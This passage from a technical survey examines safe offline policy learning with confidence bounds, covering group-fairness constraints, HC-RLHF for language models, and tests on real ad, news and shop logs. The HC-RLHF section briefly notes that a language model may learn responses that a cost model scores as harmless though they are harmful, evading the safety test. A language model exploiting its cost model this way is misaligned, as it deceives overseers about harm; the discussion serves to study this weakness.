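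Sakhi and colleagues also used the labels to check the policies themselves. The bounds with the best guarantees led to the policies with the highest true reward, so tighter bounds also helped the learner choose better policies. Their experiments show that guaranteed improvement was achievable on realistic numbers of records even before the logarithmic smoothing bound, at least with exact propensities. The experiments did not include a separate limit on harm.

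### Limits on the gap between groups

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) tests GC-PG, a gradient method with a multiplier that penalises constraint violations, much as a NeurIPS reviewer had suggested for RobinHood. At each step, GC-PG makes a doubly robust estimate of each group's average reward. While the gap between groups exceeds the tolerance, the multiplier grows, giving more weight to the worse-off group's rewards and less to the better-off group's. If it grew without limit, the better-off group's rewards would eventually get a negative weight and the algorithm would optimise for lower rewards in that group, so the paper suggests capping the multiplier. GC-PG does not include a safety test at the end.

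The experiments used three converted data sets, on drug consumption (1,876 people), income (48,759) and school grades (2,392). The table shows averages over 30 runs with a random logging policy. Each cell gives the reward, then the gap between the two groups.

| Data and groups | Tolerance | No constraint | GC-PG | RobinHood baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, by education | 0.03 | 0.526, gap 0.086 | 0.521, gap 0.033 | 0.137, gap 0.024 |
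| Drugs, by gender | 0.03 | 0.470, gap 0.081 | 0.489, gap 0.046 | 0.123, gap 0.018 |
| Income, by gender | 0.07 | 0.792, gap 0.165 | 0.801, gap 0.061 | 0.757, gap 0.083 |
| Income, by race | 0.05 | 0.805, gap 0.084 | 0.798, gap 0.058 | 0.775, gap 0.035 |
| Grades, by parents' education | 0.07 | 0.611, gap 0.138 | 0.612, gap 0.049 | 0.507, gap 0.042 |

(Another table in the paper has the two income rows the other way round, so one of them has the labels for gender and race swapped.)

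GC-PG narrowed every gap considerably with almost no loss of reward, but it often missed its target. The paper also reports results for two other logging policies, and in six of the 15 combinations overall, the average gap was still above the tolerance. A service that needs a dependable limit would have to add a safety test and accept that some GC-PG policies would fail it.

The drug results do not fit the paper's explanation that RobinHood earned low rewards because it was too cautious. With four possible actions, guessing at random earns about 0.25. The random logging policy had a gap of only 0.006 by education and 0.021 by gender, so it met the limit of 0.03 and still earned almost twice as much as the RobinHood baseline. A policy that is wrong about nearly everybody also has a small gap, and the search seems to have found policies of that kind.

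The baseline also broke limits that RobinHood should enforce. On the income data with one of the other logging policies, its average gap was 0.095, with a standard deviation of 0.011, against a tolerance of 0.07. These figures imply that more than four-fifths of the runs exceeded the limit, whatever the distribution of the gaps. The paper describes a safety check at every step of the search, whereas RobinHood's guarantee depends on a single test of the final policy on separate records. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against RobinHood itself.

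A fourth data set has 320,120 records from a real programme that reminds patients to pick up their prescriptions, with twelve possible times for sending the message. Women picked up 73% of their prescriptions and men 69%. Maximising the pick-up rate raised these figures to an estimated 80% and 73%, which widened the gap from four points to seven. With the constraint, the estimates were 79% and 75%. Unlike the gaps in guessing accuracy, this gap measures a benefit that people receive. But there are no labels to check the estimates against, and nobody randomised the timing. The programme sent each message as soon as the medicine was ready, which the paper treats as a stand-in for random choice. If patients whose medicine is ready in the morning differ from the rest in ways that were not recorded, the estimates for both women and men could be wrong.

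### Language models

Answering a prompt is also a contextual bandit problem for a language model. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and each exchange has one step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses this framing to apply the Seldonian design to language model training, with a method called HC-RLHF.

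In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from that second model. HC-RLHF builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm. HC-RLHF works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons.
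2. Split the prompts into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. During training, its average cost plus a widened margin must stay at or below a threshold τ.
4. Let the trained model answer the test prompts, score its answers with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost with Student's t.
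5. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and No Solution Found otherwise.

The margin in step 3 has the same purpose as RobinHood's doubled margin.

In step 4, the trained model must generate new responses. The pseudocode takes pairs of prompts and responses from the test data, but the proof works only if the average cost of those responses equals the trained model's expected cost, which old responses would not ensure. With new responses, HC-RLHF needs neither propensities nor importance weights. Avoiding the weights helps because the weight of a long response is a product over all its words. If the trained model made each of 200 words 5% more likely than the old model did, the weight would be about 17,000.

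The pseudocode also mistakenly compares the bound on the average cost with 0 instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but with τ = −12 a model with an average cost of −1 could pass.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the failure rate with Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three language models, because repeated training takes a lot of computation. They set τ to 0 and δ to 0.1, and resampled 1,000 training examples for each of 30 trials. None of the 30 models was unsafe when checked on a large held-out data set. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so it barely supports the claimed limit of 10%, if the resampled trials count as independent. Because none of the models was unsafe and all 30 passed the safety test, the experiment does not show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

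A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 reserved for the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues lowered the threshold in steps and checked whether each trained model met it.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

This is expected, because only HC-RLHF trains with a margin. But each entry comes from a single trial, as Chittepu and colleagues point out, so the table cannot give a failure rate for either method.

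GPT-4 also compared the responses of the two Llama models. On 100 test prompts, it rated HC-RLHF more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, the result was 46 to 29, with 25 ties. On a separate set of prompts about subjects such as crime, insults and privacy, HC-RLHF won 28% of the comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest. These percentages imply 83 prompts, with 23 wins and 14 losses. If the two models were equally good, a lead at least as large as the one for helpfulness would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The figure is about 6% for harmlessness and about 19% for the separate set. So the evidence that HC-RLHF is more helpful is fairly strong, but the evidence that it is less harmful is weaker, although the method constrains harm.

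The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may differ from harm as people judge it. HC-RLHF in effect uses the direct method, so more test prompts do not correct the cost model's errors. Training can make the problem worse, because the language model learns to give responses that the cost model scores as harmless, including some that are harmful. The safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model, so it also scores these responses as harmless.

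The zero point of the scale is also uncertain. The cost model learns from comparisons, through the formula

Pr(response 1 is more harmful than response 2) = σ( C(x, response 1) − C(x, response 2) )

where C is the cost and σ turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to the cost of every response leaves the differences unchanged, so the comparisons fit the new scores equally well. Safe RLHF has extra terms in its training that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these out. A threshold of 0 or −12 is then a position on the scale of one particular cost model, and it doesn't correspond to any definite amount of harm.

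Even with a perfect cost model, the constraint limits only the average cost, and costs can be negative. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model is safe by this definition.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by having people judge the final responses. Suppose at most 5% of responses may be harmful, and raters label 1,000 fresh responses as harmful or harmless. With an exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, the model passes if they find no more than 38 harmful ones. The guarantee would cover harm as those raters judge it, for prompts like the ones in the test. The cost model would still be useful for training, where the method needs far more judgments than people could supply.

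## Tests on the logs of working services

In the experiments above, the researchers usually drew the actions themselves and knew every propensity. On a busy website, several teams write the software, the log omits some of its rules, and the same users keep coming back. The log may therefore break the theory's assumptions without anyone noticing, and it has no hidden labels that would give the true value of g. The company can still look for faults by checking that the stored propensities fit the recorded actions, or by running a candidate policy on part of its traffic and comparing the result with the estimate from the log.

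### Randomising on purpose

Importance weighting only works if the logging policy makes some random choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes how to add them to a system that places ads beside search results, using Microsoft's Bing as its example. The system scores the eligible ads, uses the scores and the advertisers' bids to choose ads and prices, and then records the clicks. If the scores contain some randomness, an analyst can use the log to evaluate a new scoring model. Each record is weighted by the probability of its scores under the new model divided by their probability under the old one. The probabilities of the later steps are the same under both models and cancel out, so the analyst doesn't have to model how users decide to click.

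The paper also has a way to clip weights without hiding harm. It sets every weight of R or more to zero, then allows for the most that the discarded records could have contributed. If costs lie between 0 and M, then apart from chance the true cost lies between

Ĉ and Ĉ + M(1 − W̄)

where Ĉ is the clipped estimate and W̄ is the average clipped weight. In the ten-record tutoring log, R = 2 discards the two beginners who took tutorial B. The clipped dropout rate is 0.05 and the average clipped weight is 0.6, so the range is 0.05 to 0.45. A dropout limit needs the upper end, which is also the figure we get by weighting the students who stay and subtracting the result from 1. In practice the paper sets R to the fifth-largest weight in the data and reports very consistent results, though it concedes that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data.

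These estimates assume that advertisers do not react to the change. Raising revenue per page often costs advertisers money, and they may respond weeks later by bidding less. The paper's preferred measure is clicks per page, because more clicks usually benefit both sides.

### Do the weights average 1?

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a public log of over 103 million ad impressions from Criteo, an online advertising company. Each ad is a banner showing one to six products. The logging policy fills the places one at a time by random draws that favour high-scoring products, and multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the banner's propensity.

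The published log includes every impression that led to a click but, to save space, only a random tenth of the others. Analysts must therefore count each unclicked impression ten times. Without this correction, the click rate for one-product banners would appear to be about 5%, when the real rate is 0.54%.

The weights of any candidate policy should average 1 if the propensities are right and the log covers the policy's actions. For a policy that fills banners completely at random, the average was 0.982 ± 0.012 with one product and 0.931 ± 0.048 with two (99% intervals). Neither interval contains 1, so the log fails this test even for the simplest banners.

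Lefortier and colleagues also tested policies that act at random only some of the time and otherwise follow the logging policy. The logging policy's own weights are all exactly 1, so a policy that is one-eighth random has one-eighth of the fully random policy's shortfall and an interval one-eighth as wide. Its average weight on one-product banners is 0.998, which is closer to 1 only because of this scaling and is not additional evidence.

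The likeliest cause is the size of the weights, which depends on the inverse of the propensity.

| Products in the banner | Impressions in the log | Largest inverse propensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 million | 536,000 |
| 2 | 36 million | 338 million |
| 3 | 23 million | 32 billion |
| 6 | 14 million | 2.3 million billion |

Six places can be filled from 60 candidate products in about 36 billion ways. Most logs will contain almost none of the rare banners with enormous weights, so the average weight is usually below 1 and the interval around it is too narrow. With three or more products, the intervals for the more random policies clearly excluded 1, and Lefortier and colleagues limited their benchmark to one-product banners.

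Wrongly stored propensities could produce the same shortfall, and the test cannot distinguish between the two causes. A log with wrong propensities can also pass the test, because propensities that are too high for some users and too low for others can still give an average of 1.

Suppose a click were the harm that a service had to limit. Weighting the clicks on one-product banners gives the random policy a harm rate of 0.48%. Weighting the impressions without a click, and subtracting the result from 1, gives 2.3%. The missing 1.8% of the weight accounts for the whole difference, so a service that used the second, more cautious estimate could not certify a limit below 2.3%, even with 21 million records.

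### Replaying the news

Running the policy is a stronger test because it can reveal problems that don't show up in the weights. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes such a test on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news article from a pool of about 20. For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors saw articles chosen uniformly at random, which produced about 40 million records.

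Their method, called replay, goes through this log one record at a time. It keeps a record if the candidate policy picks the article that the visitor saw, and skips it otherwise. About one record in 20 matches, or 2 million in all, and the estimate is the click rate among those records. For a fixed policy that always picks the same article in a given context, this is equivalent to self-normalised weighting, with weights of 20 for matches and 0 for everything else.

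During the same ten days, another group of visitors saw whichever article currently had the highest estimated click rate. Li and colleagues replayed those choices on the random log. The replay estimates were very close to the live click rates, for each day and for individual articles with more than 20,000 views. Li and colleagues published only click rates divided by a secret constant, so outsiders cannot work out the absolute error.

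The match required a correction because visitors in the live group often saw the same article several times and presumably became less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group kept seeing different ones. Li and colleagues therefore counted one person's consecutive views of an article as a single view. The propensities were correct, so checking the average weight would not have revealed this problem.

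Yahoo also sometimes forced an article onto the page for a set period, and the log did not record these rules, so Li and colleagues could not remove their effect. For each of three learning algorithms, they divided each day's replayed click rate by the live one. The ratio varied from day to day but was similar across algorithms on any given day. Over 16 days, a line fitted to the ratios of two simple algorithms had a slope of 1.019. Over 18 days, the slope for a simple and a personalised algorithm was 1.113, so replay may have favoured one of them by around a tenth.

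Replay was thus better at comparing policies than at predicting their absolute click rates. Such hidden rules would therefore affect a "no loss" constraint less than they would affect a fixed limit.

Replay has a further weakness when it is used to test policies that keep learning. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this weakness time acceleration. A news article stays active for a few hours to two days. Replay discards 19 of every 20 visits, so the algorithm has far fewer chances to learn about an article before it disappears. A policy that is fixed before the test does not have this problem.

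### Two policies in the same week

Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, released about 26 million records from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. For seven days in late November 2019, the shop randomly assigned each impression to one of two policies: one that chose items uniformly at random, and one that used Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more likely it is to be the best. With both logs, anyone can estimate the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log and compare the estimate with the random policy's actual click rate.

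The random policy's click rate was 0.35% when the shop recommended from all 80 items, 0.51% for men's items and 0.48% for women's. Thompson sampling got 0.50%, 0.67% and 0.64%. The table shows the typical error of each estimate as a percentage of the random policy's click rate, first with 10,000 records and then with 300,000. The last row, calculated from the published click rates, shows the error from taking an unweighted average of the Thompson sampling log.

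| Method | All items | Men's | Women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 54%, then 14% | 72%, then 15% | 66%, then 16% |
| Direct method | 23%, then 29% | 60%, then 15% | 56%, then 17% |
| Doubly robust | 34%, then 14% | 73%, then 12% | 64%, then 17% |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 22%, then 9% | 73%, then 9% | 64%, then 12% |
| No correction | 47%, then 43% | 35%, then 32% | 37%, then 33% |

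With 10,000 records, every correction method was less accurate for men's and women's items than the uncorrected average. Only about 50 people in 10,000 click, and the weights amplify the noise from those few clicks. With 300,000 records, every method was more accurate than the uncorrected average. Correction can therefore make an estimate worse when the log is small and the outcome is rare.

Shrinking the weights gave the best results in the large logs, but the amount of shrinkage mattered. On the full range of items, the automatic setting gave an error of 0.000323, compared with 0.000245 for the best setting tried. Saito and colleagues conclude that the field needs a reliable way to choose and tune estimators from the log alone.

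The conditions for the comparison were favourable. Both policies ran in the same week on the same site, so the customers and the season did not change. Each impression showed three items, and Saito and colleagues assume that clicks on one item did not depend on the other two. They calculated the propensities by simulating the policy from its saved settings. This works well for common items but less well for rare ones. With 100,000 simulated draws, for example, an item with a probability of one in 10,000 would come up about ten times, give or take three.

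Their main results measure the size of the errors, not how often a 95% bound fails. The same pair of logs could be used to measure the failure rate, by drawing many samples from one log, calculating a bound from each, and counting how many bounds fall on the wrong side of the click rate in the other log, though the result would still describe only one shop in one week.

### Clicks instead of harm

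The Yahoo, Criteo and ZOZOTOWN logs record clicks, which companies want, and none of the published tests on these logs sets a limit on a harm. A log of clicks would not show, for example, whether customers sent back more of the clothes that one policy recommended.

Even if someone records rare harms, these logs are too small to show that a policy keeps them rare enough. The random policy's log for the full ZOZOTOWN range has 1,374,327 records, so each of the 80 items appears in about 17,000. Suppose a candidate policy always shows the same item, and the shop accepts at most one serious complaint per 10,000 impressions. At exactly that rate, we would expect fewer than two complaints in the 17,000 matching records. Even if there were none, the 95% upper bound on the complaint rate would be 1.7 in 10,000, so the policy would fail the safety test.

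These services are also unusually easy to randomise. Lefortier and colleagues say that shuffling products in a banner costs little, whereas doing the same in web search would cost much more. A hospital has even less freedom to choose at random, so its propensities for unusual treatments would be smaller or zero, and estimates from its logs would probably be worse than those from an online shop.

### Text messages with a limit on cost

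Unlike the click logs, the text-message experiment that Cho and colleagues analysed has a real guardrail, the cost of the messages. A large consumer technology company assigned each of two treatments with probability 1/2, so no importance weight could exceed 2. The full data set has about 1.2 million records.

Almost all of the records were used to build a list of 2,949 candidate policies, each of which applies a cutoff to a score. About 13,000 remained for choosing and testing a policy. A safe policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline policy and raise the cost of messages by no more than 50%. The accepted failure probability for both limits together was 10%.

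Cho and colleagues compared SNPL with two alternatives. SNPL adds noise to its search so that it can choose and test policies on the same records. For the first alternative, data splitting, they used 25%, 50% or 75% of the records to choose a policy and the rest to test it. For the second, they tested all 2,949 policies at once with a Bonferroni correction, which is a union bound. They drew simulated logs of various sizes from the 13,000 records, with repeats allowed, and ran each method 300 times.

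With 12,000 records and bounds that hold for any log size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative, and its average gain in user retention was about two and a half times as large. With 1,000 records and approximate bounds, SNPL returned a policy about 30 percentage points more often than the best alternative. At 4,000 records, however, the Bonferroni correction produced a larger gain in retention than SNPL did.

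SNPL and the Bonferroni correction never returned a policy that broke a limit. Data splitting with approximate bounds did so in up to 44% of the cases in which it returned a policy. This happened with 500 records or fewer, when three-quarters of them went into the search, leaving at most 125 for the test. Data splitting may still have met the guarantee, which counts every run, including those that kept the baseline. If it returned a new policy in fewer than 23% of runs, its overall failure rate was within the accepted 10%.

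No failures in 300 independent runs would put the failure rate below 1%. But these runs were not independent, because they all reused the same 13,000 records, and Cho and colleagues had to estimate which policies were safe. For some policies, the gap to a limit was less than a hundredth of its standard error, so it was impossible to tell from these data which side of the limit they were on.

The experiment also does not show why SNPL did so well, since the noise in its search makes the ten policies it keeps almost a random selection from near the top of the list. If the policies near the top happened to be good, an analyst could have chosen the first ten in advance and tested only those, with no noise and a slightly tighter bound. The published comparison does not include this option.

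The results were very different on simulated data in the paper's appendix, where, with 2,500 policies, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs and the Bonferroni correction did so in 54%. Cho and colleagues explain that they designed SNPL for long lists of policies whose effects are small compared with the noise, and that the simulated effects were larger. That may be right, but a nearly random choice of ten policies would also do badly if few policies near the top of the list were safe.

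Cho and colleagues judged the policies on the held-out records. They do not report that the company went on to use one.

### After the certificate

The most direct test of a safety guarantee would be to certify a policy from a log, put it into service and measure the harm it does. None of the studies in this section did all three. Yahoo and ZOZOTOWN ran policies they had not certified. Cho and colleagues certified policies but report no live results. Schmucker and colleagues' study of an online tutor came fairly close, since a policy learned offline later improved outcomes for real students, but the trial did not test a limit on harm.

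In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) describe an algorithm that a search engine could use to keep learning a new ranking policy from the log of its current one. The action is a ranked list of documents, and the reward comes from clicks. The algorithm switches to the new policy only when the lower confidence bound on that policy's reward is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's reward. Jagerman et al. note that companies already check new policies on held-out data before using them, and they present the proof of safety as their addition.

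Jagerman and colleagues' proof limits the chance of switching to a worse policy to 2δ at any one moment, but the algorithm checks after every record, so the chance of at least one bad switch can be much higher. The algorithm also calculates the bounds from the same records it used to learn the new policy, while the borrowed bound applies to a policy chosen without them. The method was tested on text classification and document retrieval, so the results do not show how often it would make a live search engine worse.

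Researchers can also use data from a real service to build a simulation. In one experiment, Kiyohara and colleagues trained a neural network on about a million film ratings from the MovieLens website and used it to generate the reward for any film and user. They then created 500,000 artificial records with 800 familiar films and 200 new ones. Their safe method almost always kept the reward above 95% of the logging policy's, but it hardly ever recommended a new film. The propensities in this log are exact by construction, so the experiment cannot reveal the kind of fault that Yahoo's unrecorded rules caused.

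A service that has certified a policy can check it by first using it for a small share of users. The policy then produces its own records, and every importance weight is 1. In the earlier example with weights of up to 20, this would cut the records needed from about 60,000 to 150. The check doesn't use propensities, so it would also catch errors in them, although the first 150 users still bear the risk.

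One such release can expose a bad estimate, but it provides little evidence about δ. To confirm a failure probability of at most 5%, a company would have to certify and release at least 59 policies and find that none broke its limit. At one release a week, this would take a little over a year, but policies learned from overlapping logs would not be independent trials.
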